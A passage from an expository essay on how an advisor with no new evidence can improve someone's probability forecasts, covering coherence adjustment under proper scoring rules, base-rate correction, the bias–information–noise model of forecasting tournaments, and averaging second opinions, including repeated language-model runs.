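The gain is certain for a geometric reason. The user's beliefs can be plotted as a point, with her belief in rain on one axis and her belief in a dry day on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for dry weather, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from her point to the outcome. Her point, (0.7, 0.5), is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). Moving there takes her at a right angle to the line, so by Pythagoras her squared distance from either outcome falls by the square of the distance she moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

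When the beliefs concern more complicated sets of events, the gain can be larger than the squared distance, but never smaller. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecaster who gives 95% to one event and 55% to another that must happen whenever the first does, like someone who thinks a ceasefire by Christmas is more likely than a ceasefire by New Year. The nearest coherent beliefs are 75% and 75%, and the squared distance is 0.08. If both events happen, or neither does, the penalty falls by 0.08. If only the second happens, it falls by 0.48, because lowering the first probability and raising the second both bring the beliefs closer to what happened.

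For any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set has a better total score however things turn out. Mathematicians say the coherent set dominates the incoherent one. No other set of beliefs dominates a coherent set. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti discovered this result for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues prove it for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule.

This guarantee is stronger than the one recalibration offers, because it holds in every case and not just on average, but it applies only to the total. The advisor can't tell from the contradiction alone which belief is wrong, so the correction may make one of them worse. Suppose that 70% was the best available probability of rain. Moving from 70% to 60% makes the user's belief about rain worse by 0.01, while moving from 50% to 40% makes her belief about a dry day better by 0.03. If her only decision depends on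 her belief about rain, the advisor has done her a disservice.

### Coherence adjustment on real forecasts

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the improvement in five collections of forecasts by students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person judged 34 events. Ten were simple, such as a stock beating the market, and 24 were combinations, such as one event happening and another not. People often give a combination a higher probability than one of its parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. The researchers adjusted each person's answers separately, using only those answers and the logical relations between the events. They also measured separation, which is the average probability a person gave to events that happened minus the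 average given to events that didn't.

| Subject of forecasts | Brier score before | Brier score after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.140 | 0.186 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Houston property and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 0.210 |

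The Brier scores improved by between 9% and 19%. The theorem guarantees some improvement in the scores but not the better separation, which is the more interesting result. A person who gives 60% to "A and B" but almost nothing to B has made two conflicting judgements about B. The adjustment uses each to correct the other, so it draws on evidence that she had but used in only some of her answers.

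These figures are less impressive because the adjusted forecasts in the stock and Houston collections were still worse than answering 50% to everything, and because the experimenters deliberately asked for many logically connected judgements, which gave people plenty of chances to contradict themselves. Someone who asks an advisor about one event gives only a single probability, which can't be incoherent by itself. The advisor would have to ask further questions, such as how likely the opposite is or how likely each route to the event is.

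Checking all of a person's beliefs for coherence also takes a lot of computation, and finding the nearest coherent set becomes infeasible in general as the number of events grows. The same researchers instead repeatedly checked small groups of related events, at most three at a time. Their program processed 1,598 events in about ten seconds, while an older method took hours. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) apply the same general idea to conflicting expert forecasts and to beliefs elicited from language models.

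### Does accuracy require coherence?

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a dominance argument of this kind to defend the general norm that rational people should obey the laws of probability. He argued that anyone who breaks them could hold other beliefs that would be more accurate however events turn out. Earlier defences had relied on the threat of losing money to a bookmaker, whereas Joyce assumed only that people want their beliefs to be close to the truth.

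The argument depends on how one measures closeness to the truth. John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects in *Scoring rules* that its conclusion comes mostly from the choice of score and little from the idea of accuracy itself. He has a point. Suppose that exactly one of three horses will win, and that we penalize each belief by the absolute difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Giving each horse one third is coherent, and the total penalty is always 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Giving every horse 0% is absurd, but the total penalty is always 1, so the incoherent beliefs dominate the coherent ones under this score.

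Defenders reply that the plain gap is a bad measure because it isn't proper. The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extends it to scores that are not sums over separate events, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) weakens the conditions further. The advice also changes little from one proper score to another. Under the logarithmic score, the correction for the rain example is 60.4% and 39.6%, and the penalty falls by 0.043 whether or not it rains.

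This reply is only partly convincing. By definition, a proper score rewards honesty in people whose beliefs are already probabilities, but it gives someone with incoherent beliefs a reason to report coherent ones that she doesn't hold. A sceptic who asks why beliefs should be probabilities could fairly complain that the answer is built into the score. This matters less for an advisor, because if the user has good reasons to care about her Brier score, improving it is a real benefit whether or not it shows that beliefs should be probabilities.

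A more practical objection is that the theorem doesn't show which coherent beliefs to adopt. Suppose the user got 70% for rain from an excellent weather service and made up the 50% for a dry day. She should keep the 70% and change the 50% to 30%. This repair doesn't dominate her original beliefs, because it raises her penalty from 0.74 to 0.98 if the day stays dry (last row of the rain table). But if the weather service is right, her expected penalty is 0.46 with her original beliefs, 0.44 after the repair that guarantees a lower penalty, and 0.42 after changing only the 50%. An advisor who knows where each belief came from should therefore change the less reliable one, even though this gives up the guarantee.

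Psychologists have also questioned whether coherent people are more accurate. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues describe early experiments by Wright and others that found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy. They argue that those experiments were too small and measured incoherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel out. More recent studies do find a relationship, although in Collins and colleagues' own analysis, a person's coherence on one task poorly predicted her accuracy on another. None of this contradicts the theorem, which compares a person's beliefs with a repaired version of the same beliefs, not with another person's. Someone can be coherent and still badly wrong, for example by giving rain a 5% chance and a dry day 95% before a storm.

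### Neglected base rates

Suppose a user knows that 5% of ceasefires collapse in their first week. She also follows a commentator who correctly predicts 70% of the collapses and 70% of the ceasefires that hold. She puts the chance of collapse at 70% when the commentator predicts a collapse, and at 30% otherwise. Her expected Brier score is 0.21. If she had ignored the commentator and said 5% every time, it would have been 0.0475.

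The advisor can correct this error by multiplying the odds of her forecast by the odds of the base rate. A forecast of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and a base rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying them gives 7 to 57, or about 11%. Her 30% becomes 3 to 133, or about 2%. These are the probabilities that a perfect reasoner reached from the same kind of signal in the previous section. They lower the expected score to 0.0458, and almost all of that improvement comes from restoring the base rate. The advisor applies the same multiplication to every forecast and doesn't need an opinion about any particular ceasefire.

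Such a rule can make an estimate worse if it corrects a mistake the user hasn't made. If she had already allowed for the base rate and said 11%, the rule would move her below 1%. The advisor needs some idea of how she reached her number, from her record or by asking her.

If the user had never heard the 5% figure, telling her would count as giving her new evidence. Much useful advice consists of looking up how often similar things have happened, which the user could have done herself but didn't. How much of her error an advisor can correct without new information then depends on whether we count a statistic she could easily have found as part of her evidence.

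### Bias and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) describe three ways in which forecasters differ. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the part that doesn't. They estimate all three on a transformed scale for real forecasts, but introduce them with a game in which the forecaster gives the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. In a game this simple, one can use the probabilities directly.

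Let b be the base rate and let bias be the average forecast minus b. Measure information by the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is the average product of their distances from their own averages. Noise is the variance of the forecasts minus that covariance. Multiplying out the squared gap between forecast and outcome gives

expected Brier score = b(1 − b) + bias² + noise − information.

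| What the forecaster relies on | Forecasts | Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| The first toss and an unrelated one, taken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The forecasters in the second and third rows give each forecast equally often, but only the one in the second row has seen something relevant. Nobody could tell them apart without comparing their forecasts with the results. The forecaster in the last row knows as much as the one in the second, yet does worse than someone who knows nothing.

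Bias is simple to correct once a record has revealed it. If a forecaster's probabilities average ten points too high, the advisor subtracts ten points. Noise has no direction, so subtraction can't remove it, but an advisor can still limit the damage by pulling every forecast towards the base rate. The best fraction of the original distance to keep is

information / (information + noise).

For the third forecaster this is zero, so the advisor should ignore what she says and use 25%. For the last it is one third, so her 100% becomes 50%, her 0% becomes about 17%, and her expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.167.

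The same rule corrects exaggeration. For the user who said 90% and 10% about events that happened 70% and 30% of the time, information and noise are both 0.08 by these definitions, even if nothing about her forecasts was random. Halving each forecast's distance from 50% turns her numbers into 70% and 30%, as recalibration did. An advisor with a record of her forecasts can therefore shrink them by the right amount without knowing whether she is erratic or overconfident.

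Shrinkage doesn't fully undo noise. The last forecaster's corrected score of 0.167 is well above the 0.125 she could have scored from knowing the first toss. After the best correction, the useful information left in her forecasts is information²/(information + noise), or 0.021 out of the original 0.0625. Satopää and colleagues derive the same expression in their own model. The other two thirds is lost to noise, and no rule applied to her final number can recover it. The advisor would have to reduce the noise itself, for instance by averaging several forecasts whose noise differs.

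### The limit on resolution

In a guide to checking weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert make the usual point that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. This is true when the correction uses only the forecaster's stated number, but an advisor who can see more than that can improve resolution too. Coherence adjustment improved the separation between true and false events in all five collections of forecasts, because it used beliefs that people held but had not applied consistently.

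An advisor can also point out a pattern that the user has missed. Foster and Hart imagine a place where rain usually lasts exactly two days. After the first wet day, more rain follows 90% of the time, and after the second, a dry day follows 90% of the time. A user might keep a complete weather diary for years without noticing this. Once an advisor points it out, her expected score on those days falls to 0.09, even though her diary contains the same facts as before.

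Resolution can rise in this way until the user has drawn every conclusion her evidence supports. Raising it further takes more information. More generally, Jochen Bröcker proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that under any proper score, the advantage of a better-informed forecast comes from the resolution term. None of the corrections described here would change the forecasts of the user described earlier, who gives every ceasefire 50% because she can't tell which negotiators have secretly settled their main dispute. Her forecasts are already calibrated and coherent, match the base rate and contain no noise.

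## How much of people's forecasting error can be corrected this way?

The best direct estimate comes from a model of bias, information and noise that Satopää and colleagues fitted to a series of forecasting tournaments. Their figures imply that untrained forecasters could roughly halve their expected Brier score by eliminating bias and noise, without learning anything new about the events. The best forecasters could reduce theirs by less than a quarter. In practice, a short training course achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

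### The tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran four tournaments in which university teams forecast world events. Satopää and colleagues count over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts. A typical question, opened in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year (it didn't).

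*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, ran with its volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar things had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. It told them nothing about the particular events they were forecasting, so it is close to a pure case of advice without new information. Working in a team is a less pure case, because team members sent each other news articles as well as criticizing each other's reasoning.

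After the first year the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. If these people had just been lucky, their scores should have moved back towards the average. That didn't happen in the second year, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports the same result two years in a row. In the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.125 in the first week of a question, while untrained people working alone scored 0.13 in the last week, when they had far more news. (These scores are half the published ones, which use Brier's original scale.) But the superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.4 for people working alone, so some of their advantage probably came from keeping up with events.

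### How the model works

In the previous section's game, which Satopää and colleagues invented to introduce their model, a forecaster gives the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Seeing the first toss gives her information, and relying on an unrelated toss gives her noise. Now suppose she is biased and believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If she sees neither toss, she says 36% instead of 25%, and her expected score rises from 0.1875 to about 0.20. If she sees the first toss, she says 0% or 60% instead of 0% or 50%, and her expected score rises from 0.125 to 0.13.

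Nobody can list the coins behind a real event, so the model imagines a single total, Z*, of all the past and future signals for and against it. The event happens if the total is above zero. Z* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean, μ*, is set so that the event happens as often as its base rate requires. The forecaster never sees Z*. She forms an impression of it, Z, which three numbers describe:

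- Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*. If it is positive, she tends to think the event too likely.
- Information, γ, is the covariance of Z with Z*. It runs from 0, for someone who knows only the base rate, to 1, for someone who knows everything.
- Noise, δ, is the rest of the variance of Z. It has no upper limit.

She then states the probability

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the normal curve into a probability. This would be the best available probability if her impression contained no bias or noise. The model therefore assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Without that assumption, the method would fail. A forecaster who knew how noisy her impressions were would tone her forecasts down, and they would then look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information, namely γ²/(γ + δ).

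As in the previous section, "noise" includes overconfidence, and "bias" covers only probabilities that are too high or too low on average. The model also uses a single set of numbers for each group of forecasters, so if half of a group always leans towards yes and the other half always leans equally towards no, those leanings count as noise rather than bias. Neither overconfidence nor a consistent personal leaning is random, so an advisor could correct both from a person's record.

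### What training, teams and selection changed

Satopää and colleagues looked at forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. They kept yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and reversed them where necessary so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. By the model's estimate, such changes happened about 19% of the time. The last three columns below show the improvement the model attributes to each cause, as a percentage of the first group's expected score.

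| Comparison | Observed Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 and 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals and teams | 0.22 and 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals and teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
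| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

(The first group's score varies between rows partly because the comparisons use different questions.)

Training improved individuals' expected score by 7%, which roughly agrees with the benefit of between 6% and 12% over the four years reported in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Nearly all of the improvement came from less noise. Their information stayed at 0.34, as expected from a course that contained no news. Bias hardly changed, which is surprising because the researchers had designed the course to reduce biases such as the neglect of base rates. Part of the explanation may be the model's broad definition of noise. Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters were less overconfident than untrained ones, and lower overconfidence appears in the table as less noise.

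Lower noise also accounts for about half of the superforecasters' modelled advantage over untrained individuals. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. That seems right as a description of the gap, but superforecasters also had nearly twice as much information (0.60 against 0.32). An advisor with no new evidence couldn't supply all of that extra information.

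Superforecasters had one fault that ordinary trained teams mostly avoided. In the last ten days or so before a question was settled, they gave probabilities of change that were too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to rank first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% gets a slightly better score 19 times out of 20, but her expected score is worse by 0.002. An advisor could therefore correct this error by reminding her what the score is for.

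Better forecasting methods can still do worse on a particular question, such as whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011.

The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66.

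### Why the published shares overstate what correction can do

Satopää and colleagues also estimate how much a group's forecasts would improve if the group had no bias, no noise and complete information. They attribute roughly half of the improvement to removing noise, a quarter to removing bias and a quarter to gaining information. But most of the benefit attributed to removing noise depends on gaining information as well, so an advisor with no new evidence could remove less than three quarters of people's error, even by eliminating all noise and bias.

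An extreme example from their appendix shows how this happens. An event has a 50% chance, and a forecaster with no information and unlimited noise says 0% or 100% at random. Her expected score is 0.5. If an advisor removes the noise, she says 50% every time and scores 0.25. The other 0.25 disappears only if she learns the outcome, so correction alone can remove half of her error. But if she gets the information first, her forecasts are still random because of the noise, and her score stays at 0.5. Removing the noise then gets credit for the entire improvement. Satopää and colleagues average the credit over all possible orders, a game theory method called the Shapley value. Noise gets three quarters of the credit and information one quarter.

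The same thing happens with the estimates for real forecasters. For untrained individuals on the 191 questions used to study training, bias is 0.46, information 0.34 and noise 0.91, which gives an expected score of 0.242. Removing the noise lowers the score to 0.149, and removing the bias as well lowers it to 0.124. Only more information can remove the remaining 0.124, which is just over half of the original score. If the forecasters gained complete information first, their score would worsen to 0.255, because they would treat their impressions as certain and always say 0% or 100%, and their bias and noise would make them wrong about a quarter of the time. Averaged over all the orders in which the three could be corrected, information's share of the error is only 16%. But an advisor without new evidence can't choose among these orders, and can only remove bias and noise.

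### Removing the errors and keeping the evidence

For a forecaster with no bias or noise, the model's formula for the expected score becomes simple. Let b be the base rate, and take two normal variables with correlation γ, each of which is above zero with probability b. Then

expected Brier score = b − (probability that both are above zero).

With no information, the two variables are independent, so the score is b − b², the usual baseline for someone who knows only the base rate. With complete information, they always agree, and the score is zero. For the untrained individuals, b is 0.187 and the probability that both variables are above zero is 0.063. Their difference is the 0.124 above.

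As the previous section explained, an advisor who sees only the forecaster's final number can't get that far. The best correction leaves her with γ²/(γ + δ), which is 0.09 for the untrained individuals, down from 0.34. The table compares the scores expected from the published estimates with the scores people actually got.

| Forecasters | Observed | Model | Best correction of the final number | No bias or noise | Base rate alone |
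|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals, 191 questions | 0.21 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.124 | 0.152 |
| Untrained individuals, 140 questions | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Superforecasters, the same 140 questions | 0.08 | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.101 | 0.160 |

In the model, untrained individuals could cut their expected score by about half without new evidence. On the 191 questions, training achieved 0.016 of the possible 0.118 reduction, or about a seventh. Untrained individuals could have achieved about three quarters of the reduction by ignoring their own opinions and stating the base rate every time. Their knowledge improved their scores, but their errors worsened them by more.

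Superforecasters have much less to gain. Removing all their bias and noise would lower their score from 0.130 to 0.101, and adjusting their final numbers would barely help. Advising them to use the base rate would make their forecasts worse, raising their score to 0.160.

The individual figures in this table deserve little trust, because the observed scores are well below the model's. Superforecasters actually scored 0.08, which is already better than the 0.101 the model gives them with all error removed, so 0.101 can't be the best score they could reach. It is safer to conclude that better users have less error to correct, and the observed scores also support this. If the estimated base rates are right, untrained individuals could have improved their real scores by roughly a sixth to a quarter by stating the base rate, while superforecasters would have doubled theirs, making them worse.

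As with the ceasefire statistic in the previous section, a base rate may count as new evidence for a forecaster who has never seen it. Nobody could look up in advance how often IARPA's questions would end in a change from the status quo, although an advisor could have estimated it from earlier questions. Removing bias in the model raises the same problem, because it requires knowing how far the forecaster's average forecast is from the true frequency.

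### How far the model can be trusted

The model assumes that the hidden signals are normally distributed, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that questions are independent of one another. Independence is roughly true of the tournaments, where the average correlation between people's forecasts on two different questions was 0.12. Satopää and colleagues simulated forecasts that broke the assumptions about normality and independence, and the method still recovered the true values reasonably well. On the real data, leaving out either bias or noise made the model's predictions worse.

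The researchers also ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player chooses whether to cooperate. Some people saw about twice as many earlier rounds as the control group. Others saw a record in which the researchers had altered moves at random, or had changed cooperation into defection but never the reverse. The model correctly identified these changes as more information, more noise and more bias. The result is encouraging, but this was a pilot study, and it can't rule out that some of the "noise" in the tournaments is really a systematic error that the model doesn't account for.

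Another problem makes the estimates too pessimistic about correction. In the model, information means the signals a forecaster uses, which may be fewer than the signals she has. Someone who read an article about a secret meeting but missed its importance has low information by this measure. An advisor who explained the article would raise her information without adding any evidence. The table leaves out this kind of help because it holds information fixed.

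### Later uses of the model

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) applied the model to ways of combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Researchers have since applied the model to AI forecasters.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. For each question, the model received summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, gave a probability, and earned a reward that depended on that probability's score. They then tested it on 965 new questions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026.

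Before training, the model's Brier score was 0.186. Training with the Brier score as the reward improved it to 0.165, a reduction of about 11%, and training with the logarithmic score did almost exactly as well. The two versions improved in different ways, however:

| Reward used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic score | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

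The difference between the two rewards persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each. In both versions, the largest gain came from reduced bias, whereas training people had mainly reduced their noise. Information also rose, although the trained and untrained versions read the same articles on the test questions. Some of that rise may come from better use of the articles, a kind of help that the calculation for human forecasters leaves out. But the 7,076 outcomes were also evidence, from which the model could have learned how often various kinds of events happen. The experiment therefore separates correction from new information less cleanly than the 45-minute course did, and it covers only one language model and one set of questions.

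The test also checks the main pattern without relying on the estimates of bias, information and noise. Turtel and colleagues asked each version for five separate answers to every question and took the median. This improved the untrained version's score by about 4%, but improved the score by only about 2% for the version trained on the Brier reward.

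## How much does a second opinion help when it rests on the same evidence?

Turtel and colleagues' untrained model produced better forecasts when they combined its five answers, although it was given no new information between answers. A user can try something similar by asking a second person who has read the same reports and averaging the two probabilities. This helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If both overlooked the same statistic, averaging their forecasts won't correct for it.

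### The averaging identity

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50%, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, with a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 70%. The same relation holds for any number of forecasts:

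squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. It holds because each member's gap from the outcome is the member's gap from the average forecast plus the average forecast's gap from the outcome. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which adds up to zero across the group because the members above the average exactly offset those below it. This doesn't depend on the outcome. If the event doesn't happen, the members' errors average 0.53 and the average forecast's error is 0.49, so the gain is again 0.04.

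Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. But it can score worse than the best member, or worse than the user. In the ceasefire example, the user said 80%, the advisor said 70%, and 70% was the best available probability. The user's expected score was 0.22 and the advisor's was 0.21. Averaging the two forecasts gives 75% and an expected score of 0.2125, which improves on the user's forecast, but she would have gained more by adopting the advisor's. If 80% had been the best available probability, averaging would have worsened her expected score from 0.16 to 0.1625.

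Real forecasts show the same gap between the average member and the best one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared the simple average of two language models' forecasts of the same real-world events with each model's own forecasts. In 66% of 1,121 pairs, the average did at least as well as the better model. In a contest to judge business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that every combination of people, models or both did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, including Gemini combined with the best human judge. But the best judge could be identified only from the results, which a user choosing between two advisors usually doesn't have.

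A more varied group isn't necessarily more accurate, though people often read the identity as proof that it is. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reports the critics' reply that the terms can't vary independently. If the forecasts of 50% and 90% are replaced with 60% and 80%, the spread falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but the members' average error falls by the same amount, and the average forecast is still 70%. The first pair's extra disagreement was entirely extra error. Variety helps when people are wrong in different directions, and you can't tell from the spread alone whether they are.

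### The limit set by error correlation

Error correlation measures how far two forecasters err in the same direction on the same questions. Suppose that two forecasters are equally good, that their errors average zero with variance v, and that the correlation between their errors is r. The error of their average then has variance

(v + v + 2rv)/4 = v(1 + r)/2.

If their errors are unrelated, r is 0 and averaging removes half of the error variance. If they always make the same error, r is 1 and averaging removes nothing. For n forecasters, each pair of whom have the same correlation, the remaining variance is

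v(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. At least a share r of a single forecaster's error variance therefore remains, however many forecasters the user consults. With n independent forecasters, the remaining variance would be v/n, so any number of correlated forecasters reduces the variance no more than 1/r independent ones would.

| Error correlation | Variance left with 2 | With 10 | With any number | Worth at most |
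|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% | no limit |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28% | 20% | 5 independent forecasters |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.25 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the method of converting correlated estimates into an equivalent number of independent ones to Kish in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that when sources are dependent, the value of each additional one can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number can be worth much less than perfect information.

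The correlation between the user's errors and the advisor's also determines how accurate the advisor must be for averaging their forecasts to help her. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging improves her forecasts as long as the advisor's average squared error is less than three times her own. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging hurts her once the advisor's average squared error exceeds hers by about 23%. An advisor who is much less accurate than she is but makes different errors can therefore help her more than one who is only slightly less accurate but makes similar errors.

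Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined COVID-19 forecasts from many research groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) puts the improvement from combining them at 34%, and calculates that unbiased models with unrelated errors would have achieved 97%. The models fell into a few families, and error correlations within a family often exceeded 0.95. Some of the shortfall probably came from bias, which averaging can't remove if the models share it.

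### Shared uncertainty and the choice of weights

A high error correlation doesn't prove that two forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose the user and the advisor each miss the best available probability of 70% by about ten points, in unrelated directions. Each has an expected score of 0.22, of which 0.21 is the floor. They share that 0.21 because they face the same outcome, so the correlation between their errors is 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such advisors would leave 95% of the error, which is the floor of 0.21. Their errors are unrelated when measured against 70% instead of the outcome, and a single second opinion removes half of the error that anyone could correct.

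Graham Elliott's *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (2011) splits each economic forecaster's error into a part that nobody in the group could have predicted and a part peculiar to that forecaster. When the first part is large, all the forecasts land on the same side of the outcome, and observers may suspect herding even though the forecasts could be scattered evenly around the best available one.

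Elliott also showed that the choice of weights matters less when forecasters share more of their error. The best weights depend only on each forecaster's own errors, and the shared error adds the same amount to the total whatever the weights. In Elliott's simulation, one forecaster's own errors had a variance of 1 and two others' had a variance of 5, so the first deserved 75% of the weight. With no shared error, giving each a third of the weight would have increased the squared error by 69%. With a shared error of variance 1, equal weighting was 26% worse than weights estimated from past forecasts. With a variance of 9 it was 2% worse, and with a variance of 16 or more it was slightly better, because the small errors in estimating the weights increased the squared error by more than unequal weighting reduced it.

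In year-ahead forecasts of seven US economic series, including output, investment and inflation, the simple average also beat estimated weights for five of the seven, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Suppose that the user's own errors add 0.01 to the ceasefire floor of 0.21, and that the advisor's errors, which are unrelated to hers, add 0.02. The best weight on the advice is one third, which gives an expected score of 0.2167. Equal weights give 0.2175, which is 0.4% worse but still better than the 0.22 she would get alone. If the outcome were fully predictable, the floor would be zero and equal weights would be 12.5% worse than the best ones. The absolute difference is 0.0008 in both cases. It is a smaller percentage in the ceasefire case because most of that score comes from uncertainty that nobody can remove.

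### Asking the same person twice

A second guess by the same person is the purest case of a second opinion on the same evidence. Vul and Pashler studied this in 2008 and called it the "crowd within". According to *Shared Item-Level Error*, they found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people. The second guess repeats most of the errors in the first because it draws on the same memories and habits of thought.

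To make a person's two guesses differ more, Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked some people for a second estimate that deliberately conflicted with their first, then averaged the two. They called this dialectical bootstrapping. According to The Psychologist, the average was 4.1% more accurate than the first estimate, and 72% of people benefited. People who simply guessed twice gained 0.3%. If the two guesses were equally good and their errors roughly bell-shaped, these gains correspond to error correlations of about 0.84 and 0.99. With a correlation of 0.84, averaging any number of deliberately conflicting guesses would remove at most about a sixth of a person's squared error.

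A commentary, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, disputes the comparison between the two groups. Someone who gives the same answer twice gains nothing from averaging, and people without special instructions may repeat their first answer because they sense that they can't do better. The difference between the groups disappears with measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people repeat an answer. The critics accept that averaging one's own guesses helps, and conclude only that the special instructions are unnecessary.

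Language models make the experiment easier, because a model can answer a question again without remembering its first answer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which improved the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. By the averaging identity, ten runs achieve nine tenths of the gain available from unlimited runs, so unlimited runs would have scored about 0.141. The same arithmetic shows that a single run typically differed from the model's own average by about ten percentage points, so when the average is 70%, one run could easily give 60% or 80%.

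Averaging ten runs also made the model's probabilities more coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error in that sum fell by 76%. If the error had been pure noise, it would have fallen by 90%. So about 85% of the error was noise, and the rest was an inconsistency that persisted from run to run.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain when they averaged ten runs of their forecasting system, which improved its score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Taking the median, or discarding the highest and lowest forecasts, worked equally well. In both experiments, each run could search for its own articles, so some of the gain may have come from pooling evidence. Most of it probably came from reducing noise, as Satopää and colleagues found for simple averaging in general. Averaging can't bring a forecaster to the best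 achievable score because it doesn't remove the mistakes she makes every time.

### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

In the earlier example, two perfect reasoners each said 70%. After hearing each other's estimates, they should have stayed at 70% if they had seen the same signal, but moved to 84% if they had seen separate ones. With separate signals, each estimate is cautious because it leaves out what the other reasoner knows, so their average is too cautious for someone who has heard from both.

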